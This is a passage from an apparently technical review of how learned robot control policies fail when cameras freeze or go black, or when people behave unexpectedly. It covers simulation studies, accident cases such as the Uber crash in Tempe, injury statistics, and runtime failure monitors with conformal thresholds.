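| π0.5, no fault | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, fixed camera black | 23.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, fixed camera frozen | 2.7 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| π0.5, wrist camera black | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| GR00T, no fault | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
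| GR00T, fixed camera black | 44.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T, fixed camera frozen | 7.3 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T, wrist camera black | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GR00T, wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 28.0 | 82.0 |

For π0.5, a broken wrist camera ruined most attempts whichever way it failed. But the black image never led to sustained force above 100 N, while the frozen one did so in 36% of episodes. With the frozen image, the robot also pushed another object out of place in 42.7% of episodes, against 5.3% with the black image. (Zero cases in 150 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.)

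Episode length can't explain this difference. Failed episodes last longer than successful ones, which gives the robot more time to hit something, but 118 of the 150 black-image episodes failed too.

### How a stale image produces force

A frozen image is correct at the moment it freezes, so the policy's first commands are the right ones. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of the commanded movements with that in matching fault-free episodes, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For π0.5 with a frozen wrist camera, the median was 1.00 during the first second but −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds, when the direction of the commands bore little relation to that in a normal episode.

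Suppose the wrist camera freezes when a bowl is 10 cm below the gripper. When the gripper reaches the bowl, the image still shows the bowl 10 cm below. The simulated policies output relative motions, so the policy may keep commanding the gripper to move down. This is a plausible explanation of the forceful contact, but it is unproven because the recordings don't identify which bodies were touching when the force peaked. Some of the force could come from the arm pressing against itself.

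π0.5's movement commands had an average size of 0.67 with a black wrist image and 0.65 with a frozen one, in the model's own units, compared with 0.76 normally, so larger commands don't explain the wrist camera result. With the fixed camera, the average was 0.58 for a black image and 0.71 for a frozen one, so size may play a part. The smaller movements during a blackout resemble the drift towards an average output that Kang and colleagues found in other networks, but nobody has tested whether the cause is the same.

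A single frozen image is in-distribution, and is unusual only because it repeats or conflicts with the arm's movement. A runtime monitor that judged images one at a time would therefore notice the blackout but miss the freeze, although the freeze is the more forceful failure. In these tests the commands stayed nearly normal for about a second after the image froze, so a monitor that compares successive images would have some time to act.

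The timing of the fault also matters. When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 produced sustained force in 2.0% of episodes. It still completed 69.3% of the tasks, probably because little of the task remained.

At that stage, a blackout may also make the policy open the gripper at the wrong moment. Without proprioception, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of episodes with a black wrist image and 6.7% with a frozen one, while GR00T dropped it in 42.7% and 6.7%. With proprioception, the drop rate during a blackout fell to 4.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T, and the remaining differences between blackout and freeze were too small to be reliable. So proprioception matters a good deal to these models once a camera fails, even though the models of Cui and colleagues performed almost as well without it while both cameras worked.

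Proprioception cannot replace the sight of the object. When Suh and colleagues hid the objects from the wrist camera but not the fixed camera, success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and zero for GR00T, with or without proprioception. A policy thus depends most on the wrist camera, which also protects it against changes in lighting.

The force figures are imprecise because the software recorded force only 20 times a second and so missed brief peaks. As in other tests with the MuJoCo engine, the exact magnitudes are also partly artefacts of the simulation. The team trained each of the four policies only once, and a policy from a second run might behave differently. The direction of the result is more credible than any single percentage because the large gap between blackout and freeze appeared in both models.

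### Ten trials on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the test on a WidowX, a small physical robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They ran π0.5 ten times in each condition, with the fault present from the start. With proprioception, it succeeded in all ten trials when the cameras worked, nine when the fixed camera was black and five when it was frozen. It failed all ten when the wrist camera was black, and all ten when it was frozen.

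The real trials therefore confirmed how much the policy depends on its wrist camera. Two of the nine successes with a black fixed camera were unsafe because the arm touched something it shouldn't have. But ten trials are too few to establish that the difference between nine successes and five is real.

The experiment did not test the central result, because the team recorded contacts and drops but not force. In simulation, freezing drove joints closer to the ends of their range, but the real arm did not show this effect consistently. This may be because the real arm's policy output absolute joint targets instead of relative motions, and its controller limited the size of each step and kept the joints within their range.

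### Remedies that raise success and sometimes contact

Suh and colleagues first tried adding the fault to the training data, retraining π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the examples. Blacking out the fixed camera in training raised success from 22.0% to 94.0% when that camera was black and from 2.7% to 53.0% when it was frozen. Blacking out the wrist camera in training raised success from 20.7% to 73.3% when that camera was black and from zero to 30.0% when it was frozen. Each retrained version was protected only against faults in the camera that had been blacked out in its training data.

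The physical effects were mixed. With proprioception, practice without the fixed camera reduced how often another object moved during frozen-camera episodes, from 25.3% of episodes to 6.0%. Without proprioception, practice without the wrist camera made excessive joint speeds rarer but increased unwanted contact during a freeze from 5.9% to 10.0% of time steps.

Another remedy needs no retraining. When the software detects a black or exactly repeated image, it replaces the network's internal description of that image with the average description over normal training images. This discards the outdated positions in a frozen image. When the fixed camera's image was frozen, the remedy raised π0.5's successes from 9 to 102 out of 150 episodes, and the robot touched and moved other objects less often.

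When the fixed camera's image was black, the replacement raised the success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes in which another object moved also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image had made the robot move less, and that the replacement made it act as if it could see. When the wrist camera went black during a grasp, the replacement reduced successes from 115 to 76. The team reported contact, displaced objects and joint speeds for these remedies, but not force, so the remedies' effect on the 36% figure is unknown.

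### Successful tasks with changed movements

Altered input can change a robot's movements even when the task succeeds. Higham, Izzo and colleagues examined this in *Is Success All You Need?* (October 2026), using three VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and VLANeXt) and the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus. They compared only successful attempts, with and without the changes. In one example, π0.5 had to move a bowl onto a plate. With a changed camera angle, the robot dropped the bowl, picked it up again and completed the task, which a success rate counts the same as an attempt without a drop.

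Higham and colleagues measured how long each attempt took, how far the hand and joints travelled, how much the gripper opened and closed, and how jerky the motion was. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. They calculated it from four successive positions x of the hand, a time Δt apart:

jerk = (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / Δt³

The value is small when motion is smooth and large when it includes abrupt corrections. The team compared averages for each task and measured whether the attempts became more varied.

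In the study, some models had similar success rates under the same change, but their successful movements differed substantially. The measurements probably understate the effect of a change, because the attempts it disturbs most are likely to fail and so be left out of the comparison. A dropped bowl or a sudden correction may make harmful contact more likely, but the study measured motion and not force, so it doesn't show whether the altered movements are dangerous.

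### The Amazon drone crashes of December 2024

A single decision based on a wrong sensor reading can also cause a crash. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. According to the record of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), rain disturbed the readings of the lidar that measured the drones' height. The software treated the false readings as a sign that the drones had landed, so it cut power to the propellers in flight.

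A software update had made the lidar on Amazon's MK30 drone more sensitive to rain. The MK30 also lacked the contact switches that Amazon's older drone used to confirm a landing. Amazon rejected the suggestion that replacing those switches had caused the crashes, and said it was changing the MK30's software.

Nobody has shown that a learned policy stopped the propellers. A hand-written rule that switches the motors off at a height of zero would do the same. If so, the crashes were a design-condition failure, because the rule relied on a sensor that was unreliable in rain. The crashes are good evidence that disturbed input can bring down a robot, but not that distribution shift in a learned policy caused them.

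The error nevertheless resembles the frozen image. A height of zero is normal for a drone on the ground, so checking that value alone would not reveal a problem. Comparing it with the drone's earlier height or motion might have. The drone crashed because it responded to the false reading by stopping its propellers, which is safe only after landing.

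## People behaving in ways the robot was not prepared for

A person, unlike a bowl, moves independently and may walk into the robot's path or reach under its gripper. A robot that shares space with people therefore has to estimate where they will be as well as where they are. Either estimate can be wrong when a person is in an unusual posture or place, or moves at an unusual speed.

### From a detected shape to a predicted path

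The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber's self-driving test cars detected people and predicted their paths in 2018. Lidar, radar and cameras detected objects. Software tracked each object, calculated its speed and direction, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's possible paths from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

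The earlier positions matter because a single position contains no information about speed. The simplest prediction of how far across the road a person will be after t seconds is

x(t) = x₀ + v · t

where x₀ is the person's current position and v is their sideways speed. To estimate v from positions, the software needs at least two of them. If it has only one and assumes that v is zero, its prediction for somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second is wrong by 5.6 metres after four seconds. That is more than the width of a traffic lane.

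An unusual posture mainly affects the classification. Someone pushing a bicycle has part of the outline of a cyclist, and software that classifies her as one will predict that she will travel along the lane instead of across it. Passing on a single label also discards the classifier's uncertainty. If a classifier gives a 45% probability to "bicycle", 40% to "pedestrian" and 15% to "other", but passes on only the most likely class, the car plans for a bicycle and doesn't account for the 40% chance of a pedestrian.

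A robot can mispredict a person's path when the person is in an unusual place or moves at an unusual speed. Uber's software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still use a pedestrian's measured movement to predict a crossing, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. If a child breaks into a run at 3 metres per second, a prediction based on walking speed will be 1.6 metres behind the child after one second.

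Many industrial robots make no estimates about people. Their designers rely on a fence, or on a light curtain that stops the robot when somebody breaks its beams, and program the robot on the assumption that nobody is within reach. If a person gets past the barrier, the error is in that assumption rather than in any estimate about the person.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself in the right-hand lane, with a human operator behind the wheel, and the woman was crossing from its left.

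| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
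| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and, without that history, usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, it was "vehicle" or "bicycle", and the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction had her crossing the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer steer around her.

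The radar first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 metres away, which was early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop. The car still had about 48 metres at 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction even then would have left room to stop.

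### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required harder or more sudden braking than those limits allowed. Because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, they had the software hold back its braking in an emergency for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision completely. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

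In Tempe, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The car slowed slightly in that time, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The alarm then sounded, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Immediate full braking would have greatly reduced the car's speed at impact. Police determined that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². It had about 22 metres left when the software detected the emergency. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond and then worked at full strength, the car would have hit her at roughly 14 mph.

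Volvo's emergency braking was also off. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

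### What the board blamed, and how much was shift

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her mobile phone distracted her. She looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up again until one second before it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It named these contributing factors:

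- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks
- its ineffective oversight of operators
- its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works
- the woman's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- insufficient oversight of vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department

The hardware was sound. The driving system reported no sensor failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical condition that contributed.

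It is harder to say whether the system worked in ordinary conditions. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months across all its test locations, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. But operators were there to take over, so this record does not show how well the software performed without them.

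Uber's software was not designed for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, since it could not assign her the goal of crossing there. But the company expected its vehicles to encounter such pedestrians. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The road, the speed and the darkness were all within the operational design domain.

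Uber's engineers chose not to include jaywalking as a possible goal, to discard an object's history and to delay braking, so those parts of the crash are a design-condition failure. Distribution shift may explain why the software kept changing the woman's classification, if the classifier had learned from few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, but the NTSB report does not describe its training data. The report is also unclear about how the lack of a crosswalk affected the software. One passage gives it as a reason the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, while another says the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk.

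After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's class changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The classifier had evidently improved too, so the test does not show which change mattered most. But keeping the history would have made the classifier's errors less harmful, because the software could have measured her steady movement across the road whatever label it gave her.

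### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at the Moscow Chess Open. Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment* describes the robot as a tabletop arm with a two-finger gripper, programmed to play three opponents at once.

The accident happened during a capture, in which the robot removes the opponent's piece and then puts its own piece on the empty square. According to McGourty's *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, the robot had taken a piece from d1, and the boy recaptured there before the robot had put down its own piece. The gripper trapped his finger. Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) reported that four adults struggled to free him. He finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

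Chess officials partly blamed the boy for moving too soon. One of them said it was the first incident in the robot's 15 years of play, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022). But McGourty recalls a near miss during a game in 2010, when the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik held out a hand to offer a draw while the robot was paused. The robot played on, and Kramnik had to pull his hand back quickly. This suggests that the robot did not stop for a hand over the board, and that its good record depended on players waiting their turn.

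The chess robot's design assumed that nobody would have a hand on the square during its move, and the robot had worked for years when people behaved that way. It is less certain whether the hardware was sound. Nobody reported a specific fault, but *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) reports that the president of the Moscow Chess Federation said the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws.

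Even if the hardware was sound, the accident is a poor example of distribution shift, because none of these accounts describes a learned policy that controlled the arm. The robot may have used learned software to choose its chess moves, but that choice did not cause the injury. The accident was most likely a design-condition failure, since the arm went to the correct square for the game and its program apparently made no allowance for a child's finger there.

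### The packing plant in South Korea

On 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check the machine's sensor. The robot gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

The next day, The Korea Times (2023) carried a news agency report, citing police, that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. That wording suggests that an image classifier confused a person with a carton, but a police investigator then said that the robot was not an advanced machine with artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023).

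A simple machine can "mistake" a man for a box without classifying anything. If its sensor only detects that something is in the pick-up position, a person there produces the same signal as a box, and the robot carries out its normal grip. This is a guess about the Goseong machine, since the news reports do not include its sensor type, but it would reconcile the two police statements.

The test supports only weak conclusions here. The robot was presumably not designed for a person to be within the gripper's reach. It is doubtful whether the robot had been working normally, because the man was there to examine its sensor, and a faulty sensor would be a hardware problem. According to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, police were still investigating whether the machine was defective or badly designed, although early evidence pointed more towards human error.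 No public information supports distribution shift as the explanation.

The circumstances were not unusual either. SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death* mentions a robot that seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a South Korean car parts factory in March of the same year. People who inspect or repair a robot have to work in places that its normal program treats as empty.

### The kick in Xinjiang

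*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes a video from China's Xinjiang region, published in early June. A Unitree G1 performed a spinning kick during a show and hit a child who was watching. The child doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured. The robot weighs about 32 kg, and its joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque, though the force of a kick depends mainly on the leg's mass and speed.

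The article's subheading says that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". The article does not name them or explain the remark, and it does not say whether the robot was following a preset routine or could sense the people around it. The cause depends on how the robot was working:

- If it was replaying a routine without sensing people, no model misread the child, even if a learned controller kept the robot balanced. The failure was to let a child stand within reach.
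- If a person triggered the kick by remote control, that person misjudged the distance or did not see the child.
- If a policy used camera images to keep clear of spectators, distribution shift is possible. A child is smaller than an adult and moves differently, and the policy may have learned mostly from adults.

If the engineers did say that the robot worked as intended, the remark best fits a preset routine, because a policy that should have avoided the child would not have worked as intended. But they could also have meant only that no part of the robot had broken. A recording of the commands and sensor inputs would show which explanation is right, but nobody has published one. Until someone does, the simplest explanation is that the robot could not sense the child, and the kick should not count as an example of distribution shift.

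### What accident statistics count

None of the main collections of robot accidents gives a figure for distribution shift, or even for learned policies. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (Zuo et al., 2025) sorts 303 accident reports into seven types. "Unexpected activation" accounted for more than 60% of the accidents, and sensor and signal errors became more frequent in the later years. The other types include faulty commands, ergonomic injuries and intrusion by a second robot, and none of the seven is specific to learned policies.

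Unexpected activation covers events much more ordinary than a policy suddenly doing something strange. *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) coded the human and robot errors in 262 accident reports. The most frequent combination was a worker who had not properly isolated the robot from its power supply and a robot that could not detect people and stop. For example, a conventional robot might start its next cycle while someone is inside the cell. Suh and colleagues cite the 60% figure as a reason to study how camera faults affect VLAs. The figure is a good reason to care about unexpected motion, but it doesn't show how often camera faults or learned policies injure people.

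The categories would also hide a case of distribution shift if one occurred. Guo and colleagues classify the misidentification of workers as objects as a sensor failure, which is a type of component malfunction. A vision model's failure to recognise a crouching worker could therefore count as a sensor failure even if the camera worked perfectly. They also count the lack of a protective stop as a robot error because it departs from ISO's standards, so a "robot error" can occur even when the robot follows its program.

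In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) searched severe injury reports submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents.

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

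These figures show where robots injure people, which helps engineers decide what to protect. They do not show what kind of program was moving the robot, and Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed accounts. Adding the totals from different studies could count some accidents twice, because Guo and colleagues also took 54 of their cases from OSHA's records.

Deaths are rarer. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years through a keyword search of the national census of fatal work injuries.

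*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of injury claims. It began with 2,399 claims that matched keywords such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless". Three reviewers read each description and kept 1,076 as robot-related. In about 85% of these, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Fixed robots accounted for 87% of the claims and mobile robots for 6%.

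"Robot-related" is a broad term here and would include a worker who strained his back while lifting parts into a robot's cell. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the claims, overexertion 21%, and falls, slips and trips 11%. In 202 of the claims (19%), the robot was not powered, so no policy could have moved it.

Each claim description is only one to three sentences long, and many omit basic facts. In 55% of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it was powered. Excluding only the claims where the robot was definitely unpowered leaves 81% in which its program could have played some part. Distribution shift could therefore account for anywhere from zero to 81% of the claims, a range too wide to be a useful estimate.

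The true share in these older records is probably close to zero. The Ohio data end in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022, before the first VLA appeared in 2023. Some robots already used learned vision, but most of the Ohio claims came from manufacturing, where robots have traditionally repeated programmed movements. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk from newer robots.

The trend over time cannot settle the question either. The number of claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, which Suresh and colleagues attribute partly to better safety standards. They had no reliable count of the workers covered, so they could not calculate an injury rate. Workplace data also leave out members of the public, such as the woman in Tempe, the pedestrian whom a Cruise driverless car dragged in San Francisco in 2023, and the children in Moscow and Xinjiang.

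Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. This would help distinguish a fixed welding arm from a humanoid but would not identify the policy, because two G1s with identical motors can run different software. An investigator would also need the software version, the recorded sensor inputs and the commands sent to the motors. The NTSB had all of these for the car in Tempe, but a typical claim in Ohio has a few sentences written after the injury.

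## Detecting unfamiliar conditions while the robot runs

While a robot is moving, software can read the same sensor inputs and commands that an investigator would need after an accident. A runtime monitor is a program that tracks a policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Most monitors compute a score at every step and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold, so their designers must choose what to measure and how high to set the threshold.

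### New inputs, failed tasks and harm

A monitor may detect an unfamiliar input, a task that is about to fail, or a failure that could do harm, but a monitor that detects one of these can miss the others.

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA on ten simulated table-top tasks with the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus. They altered the input in all 1,400 runs, and the policy still completed the task in 751 of them, so an alarm that predicted failure for every altered input would have been wrong more than half the time. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when they changed the object layout to 77.5% when they moved the camera.

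*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports an extreme case of false alarms. Two simulated mobile arms had to close a box whose dimensions differed from those in training, and they succeeded in 41% of attempts. Three of the monitors tested measured how far the features of the camera images were from those in normal runs. They detected every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful run.

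A robot can fail even when its input is familiar. VLA-Scope first checks whether the starting image and instruction are new, and it computes a risk of failure only if they are. In the test, it would have classified 216 of the 1,400 altered runs as familiar and skipped the risk calculation, and 45 of those runs failed. The design also gives no warning when a policy fails in ordinary conditions.

These monitors predict whether the task will succeed, not whether the robot will cause harm. A gripper that stops short of a cup and one that drives the cup into the table both count as failures. The policies that Fan and colleagues tested broke a safety rule in 22% of their successful episodes, and a perfect predictor of task failure would raise no alarm in those episodes. Detecting the violations would require a different measurement, such as contact force or the distance to a person.

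### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

Many of these monitors set their threshold by conformal calibration, which limits the rate of false alarms. The basic version has three steps:

1. Engineers record n successful runs of the policy.
2. For each run, they note the highest score that the monitor reached at any time.
3. They sort these n values and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the false-alarm rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.

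With n = 50 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest value. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 50 recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

This argument holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the new run is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, a condition called exchangeability. It holds even if the score is unrelated to failure. A monitor that gave each run a random number would also keep false alarms below 10%, but it would detect only about 10% of failures. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on comparable runs but not missed failures. Agia points out that guaranteeing that failures are detected would also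 require calibrating on failed runs.

The 9.8% is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For any single set, the true rate could easily be four percentage points higher or lower.

Small calibration sets limit how low a false-alarm rate engineers can guarantee. With ten runs and α = 0.05, the formula sets the threshold at the 11th smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist. Using the highest of the ten guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 runs. For a test on a real robot, Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from ten successful runs, so the formula does not support a 5% guarantee there.

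Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of its runs, and a monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

### Distance from the training data

One way to measure how unfamiliar an input is uses the network's own features, the list of numbers that a layer computes from the input. The Mahalanobis distance compares a feature vector f with the training data:

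d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Dividing by the usual variation makes a deviation count for more in a feature that normally varies little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to d² in the first feature and 25 in the second.

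Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, adapted this distance to VLAs that output action chunks. The last layer of such a model computes a separate feature vector for each action in the chunk. The monitor keeps a separate average and covariance for each position s in the chunk, and its score is the largest of the distances:

score = max over s of (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ (Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s)

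The small constant λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, keeps the calculation numerically stable. These VLAs generate actions by refining random numbers, so their features would vary even for the same image. The monitor removes this variation by using the same random numbers every time.

The preparation takes one pass through the policy's fine-tuning data and requires no recordings of failures. The pass took about an hour for each of two vision-language-action models (VLAs).

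A monitor that uses this kind of distance can flag a run as failing just because the task is new. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that compared the distance to successful runs with the distance to failed ones. The paper reports ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. On one set of simulated tasks, the distance scored 0.88 for tasks in its reference data and 0.53 for a task outside it. This is a serious weakness in a monitor for VLAs, which developers build to take on new tasks.

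### Disagreement between successive plans

A policy's outputs can also indicate a problem. If a policy predicts a chunk of 20 actions and carries out 10 before replanning, the last 10 actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 10 of the new one. The two predictions usually agree when the run is going well. A policy that is no longer following its task often changes its plan repeatedly.

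The second signal in VLA-FAIL measures this disagreement for the position of the hand:

ŝ = average of |old prediction − new prediction| / v

The average covers the overlapping steps and the three spatial directions, and v is the distance the hand moves in each direction during the overlap. A disagreement of 1 cm therefore counts as 0.5 during a 2 cm movement and as 0.05 during a 20 cm movement. A lower limit on v keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the hand is almost still.

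A good policy also changes its plan occasionally, so the monitor smooths the score. Each new value is 90% of the previous one plus 10% of the latest disagreement. Smoothing reduces false alarms but delays real ones, because the smoothed score takes seven updates to reflect half of a sudden rise in disagreement.

Seligmann and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm when either the feature distance or the disagreement passes its threshold. They tested it on six real tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, using about 80 runs of each policy. Their main measure combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures detected. A perfect monitor scores 1. In detecting π0.5's failures on a task with blocks, disagreement scored 0.95, feature distance 0.73, and the combination 0.81. On a task with a drawer, feature distance scored 0.69, disagreement 0.62, and the combination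 0.68. Combining the signals protects against choosing the wrong one for a task, but it often does worse than the better signal alone.

Disagreement was good at detecting unfamiliar situations when they made the robot move jerkily. Feature distance often worked better when the policy endlessly repeated a failed attempt or fell back on default movements that didn't fit the scene. These default movements resemble the drift towards typical outputs that Kang and colleagues found in other networks.

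Comparing two single plans can mislead when several plans are equally good. A policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample "left" at one step and "right" at the next. Agia's monitor, STAC, therefore samples a batch of plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between successive batches. If both batches contain about as many left turns as right turns, the distance is small. STAC adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

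Seligmann and colleagues found that STAC, with 32 samples per step, took too long to compute in real time with their VLAs, so they tested it on recordings. Their own monitor added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to computations that took 77 and 136 milliseconds. The monitors' relative accuracy depended heavily on the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, STAC was the most accurate of six monitors for X-VLA and the least accurate for π0.5.

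Neither way of measuring disagreement can detect a policy that is consistently wrong. Agia tested STAC on changes that mostly made robots stall, drift away or put things in the wrong place, and STAC detected only 44% of the failures. A second monitor therefore used a general vision-language model to assess whether the robot was making progress, based on video of the run and a description of the task. The two monitors together detected 93% of the failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

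On the box-closing task with altered dimensions, where most failures involved erratic movement, STAC did much better:

| Monitor | Failures detected (%) | Successful runs with an alarm (%) | Mean detection time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the policy's own image features | 100 | 100 | 1.6 |
| STAC | 99 | 7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o watching video | 69 | 5 | 21.0 |
| STAC and GPT-4o together | 100 | 10 | 14.3 |

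The feature distance had by far the shortest detection time, but only because it raised an alarm in every run, so detection time is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

Agia also tested the pair on a real robot that pushed a chair up to a table. The pair detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Because there were only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70%.

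### Novelty and uncertainty together

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues present FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

FIPER measures novelty with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and engineers train the other to reproduce the first network's outputs on successful runs. The trained network matches the random one well on familiar inputs and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the squared difference between their outputs is the novelty score. Both networks take the policy's internal representation of the image as input, which makes them less sensitive to details that the policy doesn't use.

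For uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, divides the space of positions into bins and computes the entropy at each future step:

E = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of samples in each bin. If half of ten samples go to one bin on the left and half to one on the right, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the ten samples fall into ten different bins, it is ln 10, or 2.3. A simple variance could rank these cases the other way round, because the left and right bins may be far apart, although a policy with two clear options is not confused.

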